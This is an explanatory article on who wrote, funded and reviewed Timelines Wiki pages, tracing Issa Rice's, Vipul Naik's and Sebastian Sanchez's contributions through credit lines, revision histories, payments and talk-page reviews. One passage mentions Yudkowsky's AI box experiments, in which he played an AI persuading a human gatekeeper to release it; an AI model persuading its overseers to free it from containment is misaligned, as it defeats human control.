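# Who wrote Timelines Wiki: Issa Rice, Sebastian Sanchez, Vipul Naik and other contributors

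## What Timelines Wiki is and how its pages name their authors

Timelines Wiki is a public website where each page sets out the history of one subject in a long table of dated events. Issa Rice, a freelance researcher, manages the site and hosts it on a personal web domain. It runs on MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia. Many of its pages deal with AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, or with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Others cover unrelated subjects, including Bitcoin, the Gates Foundation and libertarianism in the United States. A working list of planned pages included mycology, the Delhi metro, and food and nutrition in Belgium.

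Three people have written or paid for much of Timelines Wiki. Issa Rice wrote the first version of several pages, including the general timeline of AI safety. Vipul Naik has funded a large share of the writing and done some of it himself. He also runs public data websites on charitable donations and Wikipedia traffic. Sebastian Sanchez, a freelancer, began working for Naik in April 2016. Naik writes in *People* that Sanchez has made timelines on diseases, transportation, sanitation, nonprofits and technology companies.

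What a page includes depends partly on which of them wrote it. According to Timelines Wiki's *Representativeness of events in timelines*, writers mostly read sources, add whatever has a date, follow the references and search for more. Events that are easy to find and date are therefore overrepresented, and the selection depends on who does the reading. Two writers can also have different standards for what belongs. For instance, Rice created the timeline of libertarianism in the United States and Sanchez the timeline of the environmentalist movement, so a higher count of organizations in one table doesn't show that its movement has more of them.

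### Paid writing on Wikipedia, 2015–2017

Naik was paying people to write timelines before Timelines Wiki existed. In April 2015 Naik began paying Alex K. Chen to create Wikipedia articles, on terms Naik set out in *Sponsored Wikipedia editing*. Chen earned a dollar for every 500 views of a page created that year and a dollar for every 1,000 views of an older one. Chen also earned a one-time fee, normally $25, for each page that Naik had requested or approved and that met Naik's standard of quality. Chen mostly wrote about other topics, often too briefly to earn the fee, so Naik tried a shorter list with higher prices and deadlines. Naik paid Chen $60 for the timeline of Reddit. Naik offered the same for the timeline of Uber, but Chen missed the deadline. Naik extended it twice, lowering the price each time, and eventually paid $35. Rice helped with the mechanics of the deal and suggested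 pages.

The terms for 2016 shifted further toward commissioned work. Naik cut the rate per view for pages from earlier years and had Chen write about one article a week from a list of wanted articles. Naik also tried paying Rice by the article.

On April 17, 2016, Naik advertised for more writers in *Looking for Wikipedia article writers* (vipulnaik, 2016), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for the movement. Naik had money to spend but too few people to spend it on. The articles were meant to gather information that an interested person would otherwise need hours to find across many sources. Global health was first on the list of topics. Effective altruists were giving heavily to the field, and Naik thought they had very little to read that put its current state in historical perspective. Rice had just finished a Wikipedia timeline of global health, and Naik wanted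 similar ones for malaria, cholera and influenza.

Within eight days Sanchez had published a timeline of cholera, Jesse Clifton one of animal welfare and rights, and Rice one of deworming. Rice wrote under the advertisement that Naik explained Wikipedia's rules, helped to find sources and reviewed each page before publication. Rice also reported giving feedback to some of the other paid writers, so even at this stage an article by one writer could have had help from two other people.

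A second advertisement, in December 2016, brought in nobody new. In March 2017 the experiment "came to an abrupt end", in Naik's words, after it caused controversy among Wikipedia's editors, who discussed it on their noticeboards for conflicts of interest and for administrators. Wikipedia's editors had already deleted an article Naik wrote on Animal Charity Evaluators, a group that assesses animal charities. A commenter on the 2016 advertisement attributed the deletion partly to the article's being "too positive", a complaint about tone rather than payment.

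Because of the controversy, Naik stopped sponsoring Wikipedia articles, and some of the paid work moved to Timelines Wiki, with Naik providing part of the funding. He does not claim that the controversy is also why the wiki exists. The wiki appears to have been in use by the summer of 2017, since an online bibliography dates Rice's *Timeline of AI safety* (2017) to July 25 of that year.

### The parts of a page

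Many pages open with a notice about coverage. An older copy of the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (MIRI, an AI safety nonprofit) has a notice that it offers "focused coverage of the period until November 2021" and probably misses important developments after that. The date marks the end of careful coverage rather than the last edit, so the table may still include a few later events.

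The next section is experimental and lists sample questions, like the reading questions in some books. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute*, which covers a nonprofit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from catastrophe, includes a question about which of the institute's reports have shaped policy discussions.

The "Big picture" section is a short table that divides the history into periods. On the Future of Life Institute page, it has columns for the time period, a summary of developments and further details, and the period from 2014 to 2020 is labeled "Founding and establishment of AI safety as a priority". In Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, the period that starts in late 2022 with the release of ChatGPT is labeled "Explosion of AI in the public consciousness". This section involves the most interpretation of any part of a page, because the writer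 has to decide where to divide the periods and what to call them.

The full timeline is the main table and usually by far the longest part of the page. Each row covers one event, with columns for the year, the month and day, the type of event and the details. One row in Rice's *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*, about an AI safety research group at Berkeley, has the year 2018, the dates April 28–29, the type "Workshop", and a sentence saying that the center plans its second annual workshop for those days. After the table, that page has a visual data section with a subsection on Wikipedia views.

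The section "Meta information on the timeline" comes near the bottom of the page. Its first subsection, "How the timeline was built", contains the credit line, which on this page reads "The initial version of the timeline was written by Issa Rice.", followed by a pointer to funding information. Two more subsections cover what the timeline is still missing and how to update it.

### Guidelines for choosing and wording events

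The wiki also has pages of advice for its writers. One of them, *Inclusion criteria for full timeline in timelines*, covers which events deserve a row. Each timeline is meant to have its own criteria. As of August 30, 2022, for example, the Gates Foundation timeline included individual grants of $50 million or more. Routine grants, blog posts and staff changes quickly clutter a table, and some of them fit better elsewhere, such as on Org Watch, which tracks people joining and leaving organizations. The page advises editors to start thinking about stopping at 300 rows and sets a soft ceiling of 500, partly because browsers and the MediaWiki editor handle very long pages badly.

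The timelines often include small events that an organization would seldom put in its official history, such as the first blog post, the start of a mailing list or the registration of a website. The timeline of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, has rows for early blog posts in which its staff first worked out ideas that guided them later.

Timelines Wiki's *Detail construction for full timeline in timelines* gives rules for wording. Writers should use the present tense and make each row understandable on its own, because re-sorting the table can separate it from its neighbors. A row should explain why the event mattered, including reasons that emerged only afterward, and have enough references for a reader to verify each concrete fact. Writers should also look beyond promotional sources. In its example, a GiveWell page of favorable quotations includes one from a book that suggests donors consult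 GiveWell, but reviews of the book show that it also suggested Charity Navigator, which GiveWell has criticized.

Timelines Wiki's *Timeline coherence and editorial vision* is looser, and concerns how a table reads from top to bottom. It says that good timelines contain some surprises, as long as they prove worthwhile. The timeline of Bay Area Rapid Transit, for example, has a row on Emperor Norton, a nineteenth-century San Francisco eccentric who issued a proclamation envisioning the tube that now carries trains under the bay. Writers have the most freedom in the rows before a subject's founding, since few events there have to be included.

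These three guidelines name no author, and their text uses "we". One stated purpose of the inclusion criteria is to make it easier for editors to hand a timeline on to one another, so that new rows match the old. This consistency helps readers, but the more closely contributors follow the rules, the harder it is to tell from a row's style who wrote it.

### Four traces of authorship

The credit line is the easiest evidence of authorship to read, but it contains the least information. It names the writer of the initial version and, on some pages, a person who expanded it. On the page about the Center for Human-Compatible AI, it doesn't date the initial version or separate that text from later additions. The table can help a little with dates, since a row that describes an April 2018 workshop as upcoming was presumably written before then. The credit line is also ordinary wiki text that changes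 only when somebody edits it, so a contributor can add a hundred rows without being named there.

MediaWiki's revision history is much fuller. It keeps every saved edit with its date and the account that made it, and it can display the difference between any two versions, so a reader can find out when a particular row was added and from which account. But the history doesn't establish who composed the words, because text written elsewhere and pasted into the wiki appears as a single edit by the account that pasted it. Naik keeps drafts of articles for the Timelines wiki and other sites in a public repository on GitHub, a website for sharing code and text. Rice has also kept timeline text in Git, the version-control program that GitHub is built around. Naik treats each site's contributions page as the authoritative record of Naik's own edits there, and the repository as incomplete.

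Pasting can also mislead because the page history records the text under the name of whoever pasted it, even if someone else wrote it. For example, the working list of planned pages on Timelines Wiki has held comments on a draft timeline of Y Combinator, a company that funds startups. One comment is that the draft has Peter Thiel joining but never leaving. Several of the comments are in quotation marks and followed by ticks, which suggests that whoever added them copied in a reviewer's remarks and checked them off.

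Readers can see a reviewer's part in an article on its talk page, the discussion page that MediaWiki attaches to it. On Timelines Wiki, *Talk:Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* has a request from September 30, 2024 for explicit inclusion criteria. A later round of comments repeats the request and says that it "remains", so nobody had fulfilled it by then. Anything Naik and a writer settle by email may not appear on the talk page.

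The fourth trace is the record of payments. Naik had public lists of commissioned articles and their prices before the 2016 advertisement, was tracking the main writers' edits and pay on GitHub by that May, and had a dedicated contract work site by December. Naik says the site is meant to help outsiders, the workers and Naik "better understand the work and its impact", and keeps its code and data public. Each entry has fields for the worker, the venue, the type of task, the page or project the work went into, the completion date, the payer and the payment, and often includes a note on hours. Tables total the payments by year. Naik's *Contract work related to topic Data for Vipul Naik*, a small example with no timelines, lists four tasks, all by Rice, for a total of $404.10. The rate is $7.50 an hour in one entry from 2020 and $12 in two from 2025.

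Naik has also put Rice's pay at more than $40,000 over two years, in a LinkedIn recommendation that Naik reprints. The sum covers programming, data entry and management as well as writing, so it is a poor guide to spending on timelines. Peter Hurford, with whom Naik corresponded about GiveWell and global health, sponsored some of Rice's and Sanchez's contract work, and Naik passed on the payments. A separate field for the payer distinguishes this work from work that Naik funded.

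*Portfolio of Issa Rice* refers readers to the contract work site for a more complete list of Rice's work. Few sources are better for paid tasks, since the site links a named person to a specific piece of work and its price. It leaves out unpaid work, including anything Naik wrote without a fee. Its dates also don't always show when the work was done. The site lists wikiHow research under May 3, 2020 that Rice had mostly done in September 2018.

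## The timeline of AI safety, by Issa Rice and Vipul Naik

The general timeline of AI safety has an unusually full credit line. It names Rice as the writer of the initial version, Naik as having later expanded it considerably, and Sanchez as having added graphs. It doesn't give dates or specify how much Naik added. The credit line on Rice's page about the Center for Human-Compatible AI names only the writer of the initial version.

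Rice announced the Timelines Wiki page on February 7, 2021, under the username riceissa on LessWrong, a discussion site where many people in AI safety post. Rice wrote that the original dates from 2017 and that the later updates were "mostly by Vipul Naik". This agrees with the credit line, even though Rice had the most to gain by claiming a larger share of the work. The announcement doesn't mention Sanchez, and it can't cover updates made after February 2021. Nearly a third of the page's current rows describe events after that date, and the credit line is the only statement on the page of who wrote them.

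### Rice's use of Git

A note below the credit line reads "Issa likes to work locally and track changes with Git". This means that Rice edits a text file on a personal computer instead of typing into the wiki. After a small change, such as a new row or a corrected date, Rice can record a commit, which stores the state of the file with the time and a short description. Rice can make many commits before uploading the text as a single edit.

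The wiki therefore doesn't show the order in which Rice wrote the rows, or anything Rice cut before uploading. For the smaller steps, the note refers to two commit histories, one at an "old location" and one at a "new location", and readers need both to follow Rice's drafting from the beginning.

If Naik had changed the page on the wiki, Rice would have had to copy those changes into the local file before uploading again, or the upload would have erased them. Some of Naik's text could therefore be in Rice's commits. A reader who wants to know who wrote a particular row could check the wiki's revision history for the account that first saved it, and would need the commit histories only if that account was Rice's. Naik's edits are easier to trace through the contributions page than through his "working-drafts" repository on GitHub. The repository goes back to 2016, a year before this timeline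 began, but Naik also uses it for blog posts, Facebook comments and some emails, so a reader would have to sift through a lot of unrelated commits.

The records are useful for correcting mistakes as well as giving credit. According to one row, the AI company DeepMind released its AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of simple tests for unsafe behavior, on March 5, 2017. The row cites a Bloomberg article from December 11, 2017, and the editor who added the references looked them up on March 5, 2020. Somebody probably copied the day and month of the lookup into the date of the event. Only the saved edits could show who did it and whether the row ever had the right date.

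### What the expansion added

Most of the references include the date an editor retrieved the source, which shows roughly when the work was done. Many of these dates are from July 2017, when Rice was writing the first version. Others are from August and September 2019, April and May 2020, December 2020, several months of 2022, February to July 2024, and June 2–3, 2025. But editors sometimes reuse a reference without changing its date, as with one dated May 2020 that supports a row about grants made in March 2022. Retrieval dates also don't identify the editor.

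Still, the page has grown a lot. In December 2017 Evan Sandhoefner posted a screenshot on Twitter of the timeline up to 2002, which was then a fifth of the whole. Those years are now about a tenth of nearly 300 rows. The early part has grown too. Six of its rows, including those on Samuel Butler's 1863 essay about machines supplanting humans and John von Neumann's idea of self-improving machines, cite a history of early arguments that an editor retrieved in September 2019.

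The writing also became more detailed. Rows with references from 2017 are often a single sentence. The one for Bill Hibbard's book *Super-Intelligent Machines* gives only its publication date, October 2002. Later rows tend to describe how an event was received as well. The row on the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, also covers the more than 30,000 signatures, the reservations of LessWrong commenters, the press coverage and the spread of "Pause AI" as a slogan. Given Rice's account of the updates, much of this fuller writing is probably Naik's, but the page doesn't show who wrote each row.

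The main table follows a summary of each year since 2013 and a list of inclusion criteria. The editors, who refer to themselves as "we" in the criteria, tried to be comprehensive for fiction and scientific speculation before 2000. From 2000 onward they were more selective and looked for commentary that was notable or that changed the conversation "in specific communities". The number of rows per decade therefore doesn't measure how much people were writing about AI risk.

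The specific community is often LessWrong. Eight of the eleven rows for 2025 mention or cite it, including rows for individual blog posts that few people outside the field would have seen. This focus is reasonable for a history of how AI safety researchers argued with one another, but it makes the timeline less useful for finding out what governments or most machine learning researchers were doing.

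The editors also tried to include the launch of every AI safety organization, but they know they missed some. The summary for 2018 mentions the launch of Ought, a research nonprofit, but the table has rows for grants to Ought and not for its launch. The page's list of missing items includes "The launch of Ought" and some of the work of Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher. Someone writing there as "I", without signing, says they don't know enough to decide which parts of his work are most important.

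Some items on that list are missing from the table only because nobody found a date for them. The table has three of Eliezer Yudkowsky's AI box experiments, in which he played an AI trying to persuade a human gatekeeper to let it out. He succeeded in all three, but the list of missing items includes further results that "unfortunately" have no dates, so the table doesn't include his full record.

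Coverage of recent years is patchy. According to an older Timelines Wiki notice, focused coverage ended in November 2022. The current page has no notice at the top. The table has 28 rows for 2023 but only five for 2024, none of them later than May. The 2024 Seoul AI summit is mentioned only in a row about the February 2025 Paris summit.

In May 2026, the last row in the table was still the one for May 28, 2025, about an interview with Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. No reference had a retrieval date after June 3, 2025. The row for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, still listed it as scheduled for release on September 16, 2025, though that date was eight months past. It looks as if nobody had done substantial work on the table for almost a year.

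### Why the yearly summary starts in 2013

Rice announced the timeline on LessWrong, reproducing the yearly summary and asking for corrections, events to add or remove, and opinions on whether such a timeline was useful. One commenter asked why it began in 2013, since the earlier period was arguably more interesting. The commenter pointed to the speculations of Alan Turing, von Neumann and I. J. Good, and to the founding of MIRI some twenty years before.

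According to the reply, the full timeline and the summary by period both go back much further. The yearly summary starts in 2013 because that appeared to be "around the time that enough started happening per year", and the editors might extend it backward later. The table partly supports this. It has no row dated to 2012 alone, six for 2013, 12 for 2014 and 20 for 2015. But the editors were selective about what to include after 2000, so these counts depend on their choices as well as the field's growth. As of May 2026, the yearly summary still began in 2013 and ended in 2023, two years before the table did.

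Another commenter wanted a similar timeline for near-term safety engineering and joked that with one, a good part of a paper would have written itself.

### Grants from Naik's donations site

About 60 rows, a fifth of the table, have the event type "Funding". More than half cite Naik's donations site, a database meant to gather public information on donors, recipients and the documents that discuss them. One list from the site, of safety grants by the foundation Open Philanthropy, is the source for 29 rows. Two more lists cover the Effective Altruism Funds, which pool individual donations, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports researchers.

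Grants were easy to add to the timeline because Naik had already collected their recipients, amounts and dates. Many of the grant rows contain little else. For example, the row on Open Philanthropy's November 2016 grant of $199,000 to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, for work by Peter Eckersley, doesn't explain what the work was. The row on Open Philanthropy's $3.75 million grant to MIRI in October 2017 has more detail. It cites both organizations' announcements directly and gives Open Philanthropy's reasons for the grant, including a machine learning researcher's very positive review of a MIRI paper.

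Open Philanthropy was one of the field's key funders, so a history that left out its grants would be worse. But the timeline gives disproportionate space to grantmakers that publish each award separately. They take up many rows, with awards as small as $32,000 for AI Impacts, a small forecasting project, while a company that pays for safety research out of its general budget may have no comparable entries. Timelines Wiki states that the table includes most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants and may lack recent ones.

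The last row with the type "Funding" is from November 15, 2022, and none of the 44 rows for 2023 and later has that type. A reader who overlooked the warning about recent grants and used this table to chart the field's funding would see it drop to zero after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had funded a good deal of AI safety work. Some grants did disappear with FTX, but there are probably no later rows because the editors stopped adding them.

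### AI Watch as an event of 2017

The table also includes AI Watch, Rice's own database of people, organizations and products in AI safety, which is hosted on the same personal domain as the timelines. Its row lists the first commit on October 23, 2017, and the start of work on the web portal the next day. The evidence for both dates is Rice's Git commits, and records this exact are hard to get for the timeline's own text.

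The yearly summary also lists AI Watch and the AI Alignment Prize among the initiatives that began toward the end of 2017. The same paragraph covers a $30 million grant to OpenAI and the Asilomar AI Principles, a set of guidelines that came out of a large conference. AI Watch is a small project by comparison. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, counted 24 stars for its code in early 2026. Stars are roughly GitHub's version of bookmarks, so the count is weak evidence of how many people use the website. Rice was still updating the code in January 2026.

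Rice may not have chosen to include AI Watch. The references in the row were retrieved in April 2020, when Naik was making most of the updates. Either way, one of the timeline's two main authors added a project that Rice created. The text of the row doesn't mention that Rice created it, though Rice's name is in the references and the web address. An outside historian might well have left AI Watch out of the summary of the year, but would probably have included it in a table that also lists newsletters and a subreddit.

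### Sanchez's graphs

Sanchez's credited part, the graphs, is the easiest to locate because it has its own section after the table. The graphs cover mentions in Google Scholar, searches on Google, and the frequency of "AI safety" in books from 1900 to 2020. The search and book charts date from January 2021, shortly before Rice's announcement, and the Scholar figures from May 2021.

The Scholar figures are weak evidence for the growth of AI safety as a field. Mentions of "artificial intelligence safety" rise from 683 in 1980 to 52,700 in 2019, then drop to 43,700 in 2020, but total academic output also grew enormously over those years. The count for "friendly artificial intelligence" is already 463 in 1980, two decades before Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI*, so the searches evidently picked up papers that use the words in other senses. Nobody had updated the figures by May 2026,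 so they also miss everything since the release of ChatGPT.

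## Sebastian Sanchez's commissioned timelines

Most of Sanchez's output consists of whole timelines that Naik commissioned, and the graphs for the AI safety page are a small part of it. Sanchez published the cholera timeline in April 2016 and was still answering Naik's reviews in the summer of 2024, so the arrangement has lasted at least eight years.

The number of timelines is harder to establish. Timelines Wiki's working list for Sanchez is a poor basis for a count because finished items are removed and many of the others were only ideas. Sanchez's page on the contract work site and a matching file on GitHub, both linked from the working list, are better records. Neither the working list nor Naik's reviews of Sanchez's pages include a price.

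Payments to Rice suggest that Sanchez's share of the new pages grew after 2018. According to Vipul Naik's contract work site, Rice earned $1,695 for creating timeline pages in 2017, starting in April, the month after the Wikipedia experiment ended. Rice earned another $675 for creating pages in 2018, $228 in 2022, and nothing in the other years. Rice's only pay for work on the wiki in 2024 was $275 for programming. But Naik may have written some of the later pages or paid other people to write them.

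### From proposal to payment

The "To propose" section of the working list has nearly 40 ideas, most of them with a question mark, including Groupon, skin cancer, encyclopedias and the physics laboratory CERN. A few are templates, such as education "in X country". Some include a reason, such as a note that Baidu, Taobao and two other Chinese websites were each among the ten most popular sites of 2019. A line at the top is a request for Naik to put a cross beside any unwanted topic, since that is quicker than striking it out. It looks as if Sanchez suggested many of the topics and Naik turned some down.

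Topics that Naik has requested or accepted have their own heading, but an agreed topic could wait more than a year. Mycology, which has the note "Agreed on 30 April 2018", was still pending when Sanchez began expanding the timeline of mobile telephony on June 25, 2019.

The mobile telephony entry lists six things to add, and four have ticks. One ticked item is phone coverage in subways, with a pointer to examples in the timeline of Bay Area Rapid Transit. The two without ticks are the move to IPv6, a newer system of internet addresses, and changes in voice and data plans.

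Drafts also return to the list with comments. The reviewer of the Y Combinator timeline asked for the reasons for Peter Thiel's departure, including his support for Donald Trump. The reviewer also wanted Jessica Livingston to be more prominent, because she and her co-founder Paul Graham had both said that she did most of the vetting of applicants' character. Requests like these affect the interpretation in a timeline, though the reviewer may not have written any of the text.

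The reviewer noticed that the timeline of WikiLeaks, a site that publishes leaked documents, listed Thailand's government as blocking access twice in 2010, on August 18 and November 29, and asked whether one of the dates was wrong. Someone, probably Sanchez, replied that the November date was wrong. The reviewer also complained that Julian Assange seemed to be the only prominent person in the table, and the reply points to Heather Marsh and Daniel Domscheit-Berg. Questions about the site's software and its switch to encrypted connections have no tick.

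For the timeline of food and nutrition in India, the reviewer suggested dividing the twentieth century at independence and again at the green revolution, when new crop varieties raised harvests. The reviewer also suggested a separate row in the summary for the seventeenth century, when crops such as the potato arrived from the Americas. The request to cover the potato's introduction has a tick, but the two suggested changes to the summary do not. Sanchez may have disagreed with them or not reached them yet.

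The comments are unsigned. Most are probably Naik's, but some could be Rice's, since one entry has the instruction "Ask Issa for feedback" and Naik's notes on Rice mention helping to manage other workers.

Finished tasks come off the working list once they are on the contract work site and in Sanchez's file on GitHub. Rice's file can also include tasks still awaiting payment, and Sanchez's probably can too. Removing an entry from the list also removes its comments, so readers have to look in the list's revision history to see what a reviewer asked for.

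### Naik's review of the Our World in Data timeline

In *Talk:Timeline of Our World in Data*, Vipul Naik (2024) reviewed Sanchez's timeline of a website that publishes data and articles on problems such as poverty and disease. According to its heading, dated July 28, 2024, the review was for an expansion but covered the whole timeline "rather than just the edits since the last payment". So Naik had already paid for at least one earlier round of work on the page and treated the expansion as a separate one. The heading doesn't include an amount, and it's unclear whether Sanchez had to make the corrections before Naik paid him.

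Naik thought the timeline looked "pretty good" but wanted more on competitors, including what existed before Our World in Data, what developed alongside it, and how it differed from them. He suggested Gapminder, a foundation that also presents statistics on global development, as having some overlap.

Naik also asked why the items listed as missing on the page had not been added yet. The last two looked easy, but the first three were broader, and Naik was willing to leave them for the next expansion. A page's list of gaps can thus become the plan for another round of paid work.

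Naik's other general request was for a disclaimer, because many rows paraphrased the website's views as if they were Sanchez's own. Naik didn't object to this, but suggested a note saying that neither the wiki nor the author necessarily endorsed those views. For example, a row about famines on the talk page mentions a fall in famine deaths "due to" better farming, economic development and international aid. The row gives the website's explanation as fact, so even a complete record of who typed each row wouldn't show whose opinions it contains.

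Naik then turned to individual rows. The summary by year gave May 2014 as the date the website went live, but the full timeline gave June, so he asked Sanchez to reconcile them. A row about a guest author's use of the data in her medical practice had no reference, and it called her "Gordon" after introducing her only as "a guest author".

Naik was also puzzled by articles that the website had supposedly published before its launch, and asked whether they had been open only to people with logins or had appeared somewhere else. Sanchez put a cross beside this question and ticks beside all the others. "I couldn't find early venues for those premature publications," Sanchez wrote, and offered to list the item as pending.

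The talk page has a table of four extra rows, three of them about articles from 2013, so Sanchez may have moved some doubtful rows there. Naik had reason to ask, because the famine row is dated 2013, but one of its references dates the article to 2017 and the other to December 28, 2023. There may well have been an earlier version, but neither reference shows one.

Naik finished with two outside checks. He first read the Wikipedia article on Our World in Data, and the timeline seemed to cover everything in it. But Wikipedia introduces the website as a project of the Global Change Data Lab, which the timeline mentioned only further down, so Naik asked whether Sanchez wanted to change that. Sanchez ticked the item and replied that Our World in Data had incorporated the lab in late 2018.

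For the second check, Naik asked ChatGPT for a timeline of the website and found that the result was largely a subset of Sanchez's. ChatGPT probably learned much of what it knows about the website from pages like the Wikipedia article, so this check overlaps with the first and is weaker evidence than it may seem. Both checks can catch a missing well-known event, but they're less useful for finding a wrong date in an obscure row. Naik found the conflicting launch months by reading the page closely.

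### Revising Rice's timeline of OpenAI

Sanchez has also worked on pages that other people started. An online bibliography credits *Timeline of OpenAI* to Rice alone and dates it February 8, 2018. In a review on *Talk:Timeline of OpenAI* on July 1, 2023, Vipul Naik noticed that Wikipedia used the names "Dactyl" and "Shadow Hand" for OpenAI's Rubik's Cube robot and the timeline didn't, and he left the choice to Sanchez. ChatGPT did worse on this timeline than on Our World in Data, giving incorrect dates and no events that the timeline lacked.

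Naik linked to the exact version under review. A month later, Naik confirmed that the page included the earlier suggestions, but found a gap in one edit. Somebody, presumably Sanchez, had added a row on Dario Amodei's departure from OpenAI and deleted the request for it from the list of missing items, though the row covered only part of the request.

Naik followed with two shorter reviews in the fall of 2024, labeling both "unsolicited". The table on the OpenAI page had a row for the firing of Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, but nothing on his reinstatement shortly afterward. Naik knew that the page was unfinished but called the row "actively misleading" as it stood, and invited Sanchez to copy material from the timeline of AI safety. Some sentences on the OpenAI page may therefore be ones that Rice or Naik wrote for the AI safety timeline, even if Sanchez's account saved them.

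The talk page also has 53 rows that an editor removed from the timeline, nearly all for research papers from 2016 to 2020. In an unsigned note, someone offers to restore any that turn out to be relevant. One row covers OpenAI's January 2020 study of scaling laws, which describe how language models improve with more data and computing power. In October 2024 Naik asked for coverage of the writer Gwern's theory that OpenAI had succeeded by betting on scale when rivals such as DeepMind did not. The removed row on the 2020 study would have been a good starting point for that coverage.

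### Credit lines on three AI pages

Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines* is a table of predictions about when AI will match or surpass human abilities. Its credit line lists the writer of the initial version only as "Sebastian", followed by a link to funding information. The credit line on the AI safety page names Sanchez, so someone who knows the site can work out the surname, but a reader who arrives from a search engine probably can't.

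The page's list of missing items suggests that Sanchez had help. Five links begin with "Sebastian:", but the rest of the list is unsigned and includes a category on Rice's personal wiki, several LessWrong posts, and advice to go back to early figures such as Alan Turing. Turing's name is ticked, and the table now begins with his 1950 prediction.

The unsigned advice may be Rice's. In July 2022 Naik paid Rice $7.41 for a "Timelines page outline", the only such payment to Rice. The earliest retrieval date in the page's references is July 16, 2022. The payment totals don't show which timeline the outline was for, so the timing could be a coincidence. If Rice did outline this page, the credit line omits that contribution.

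The table has only 20 rows, and four of them are for a single 2017 survey. The big picture section contains nothing but column headings.

Timelines Wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Timeline* credits its initial version to "User:Sebastian", an account whose edits readers can look up. The page also links to funding information. The table runs from Aristotle to OpenAI's unveiling of GPT-3 in June 2020, and many of the references have retrieval dates from February and March of that year.

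Two general histories of AI, one from Forbes and one from the website AITopics, account for 119 citations on the page. Some events appear more than once, with different sources. The Logic Theorist, a program from the mid-1950s that proved mathematical theorems, has three rows. The page lists an image recognition system beating humans at reading German traffic signs under both 2011 and 2017, with the same score of 99.46%. Working through one history at a time can easily produce duplicates like these. A review as close as the one for Our World in Data would probably have caught them.

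The page on the Future of Life Institute has no credit line. It also lacks the section on how the timeline was built and the link to funding information, so it doesn't show who wrote it or whether anyone paid for it. The references list November 16, 2024 as the retrieval date, which suggests that one person wrote most of the page in a short time, but naming Sanchez as that person would be a guess.

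Some rows look unreliable. The last one lists the institute's launch of a "Global AI Safety Index" in December 2024, but the editor retrieved the source in mid-November, so at best the row describes a plan. Another dates *Life 3.0*, a book by the institute's co-founder Max Tegmark, to November 2020, three years after it was published. The January 2019 conference in Puerto Rico appears twice.

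## Later additions to the MIRI timeline, and other contributors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Rice wrote the first version of the MIRI timeline in the summer of 2017, and a contributor listed on the talk page as Hith extended it in 2024.

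### The rows of 2017 and 2024

The references in an older copy of Timelines Wiki's page on MIRI show that Rice was collecting sources by June 1, 2017. According to a note from July 6, the timeline had only one event for 2007. It now has seven, two of which cite sources that an editor retrieved on July 8. By July 14 the timeline was circulating publicly. That date has its own row, with the event type "Outside review". The 2012 post in which Holden Karnofsky explained why GiveWell didn't plan to recommend MIRI has the same label.

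Editors returned to the page many times over the next few years. It shares retrieval dates from September 2019, April and May 2020, and December 2020 with the AI safety page, where Naik made most of the updates, so some of the MIRI rows from that period may well be his. In May 2022 an editor was in touch with a former chief operating officer of MIRI, and four rows cite "Personal communication" for details of that officer's career there. The reference doesn't name the editor, and readers can't check the source.

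Fifteen rows, for events from December 2021 to June 2024, cite sources that an editor retrieved between September 2 and 10, 2024. Hith probably wrote these rows, since Naik reviewed Hith's work on the page at the end of that month. They cover MIRI's change in leadership in 2023, its new technical AI governance team, and the departure of the researchers who worked on its mathematical theory of agents.

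Some of the dates in these rows look wrong. In November 2021, MIRI announced the Visible Thoughts Project, which offered money for a dataset meant to make language models' reasoning easier to follow. The table has one row for the announcement on November 29, 2021, and another on April 25, 2022, with a reference that dates it to April 2023. A row for June 7, 2024, cites a post from May 2023. Naik doesn't mention these conflicts in either of his reviews, though that July he had caught a one-month discrepancy in Sanchez's timeline of Our World in Data.

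### Naik's two reviews

In his first review on the Timelines Wiki talk page, on September 30, 2024, Naik asked Hith to bring over the December 1, 2022 row from the timeline of AI safety because it showed how MIRI's researchers were engaging with other organizations' safety plans. If Hith copied it, credit for the text belongs to whoever wrote it for the AI safety page. Naik also wanted more periods in the "Big picture" table. The last one, "2015–present", was for Nate Soares's time as executive director, but Soares had become president in 2023.

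The second review, from December 8, omits those two requests, probably because Hith had dealt with them, and repeats the other three word for word. Naik still wanted a summary by year, in which 2017 would stand out for large donations and 2018 for MIRI's decision to keep most of its research private by default. He also still wanted inclusion criteria, and suggested that Hith base them partly on what the page's writers had been doing.

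The third repeated request was harder to act on. Naik had the impression that MIRI had lost influence in the AI safety field over time, and he thought the timeline didn't convey this. He acknowledged that he might be wrong, and if so, he wanted the timeline to show him that.

The older copy has evidence on both sides. MIRI's public fundraisers brought in $2.5 million in 2017, $951,817 in 2018 and $601,120 in 2019, and it held no formal fundraiser in 2020. But Open Philanthropy's $7.7 million grant in 2020 was MIRI's largest up to then, and an anonymous donor gave it about $15.6 million in cryptocurrency in 2021. Mentions of the institute's name in Google Scholar rose from 29 in 2013 to 128 in 2017, then barely changed through 2020. These figures measure money and name recognition, and an organization can keep both while others in the field stop taking up its ideas.

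Naik himself suggested a table of what Larks, who wrote an annual comparison of AI safety charities, had said about MIRI each year. That would have been more relevant, since Larks was judging MIRI's work. But the series covers only 2015 to 2021, as Naik noted, so the table would have missed everything after the release of ChatGPT.

ChatGPT was also the first item in the December review. Naik couldn't tell from the timeline alone why MIRI had changed focus around 2023. The older copy has rows for the results of the change, including a communications strategy aimed at getting major powers to halt development of the most advanced AI systems. It has no row for the release of ChatGPT, which Naik thought had helped cause the change by affecting the wider field.

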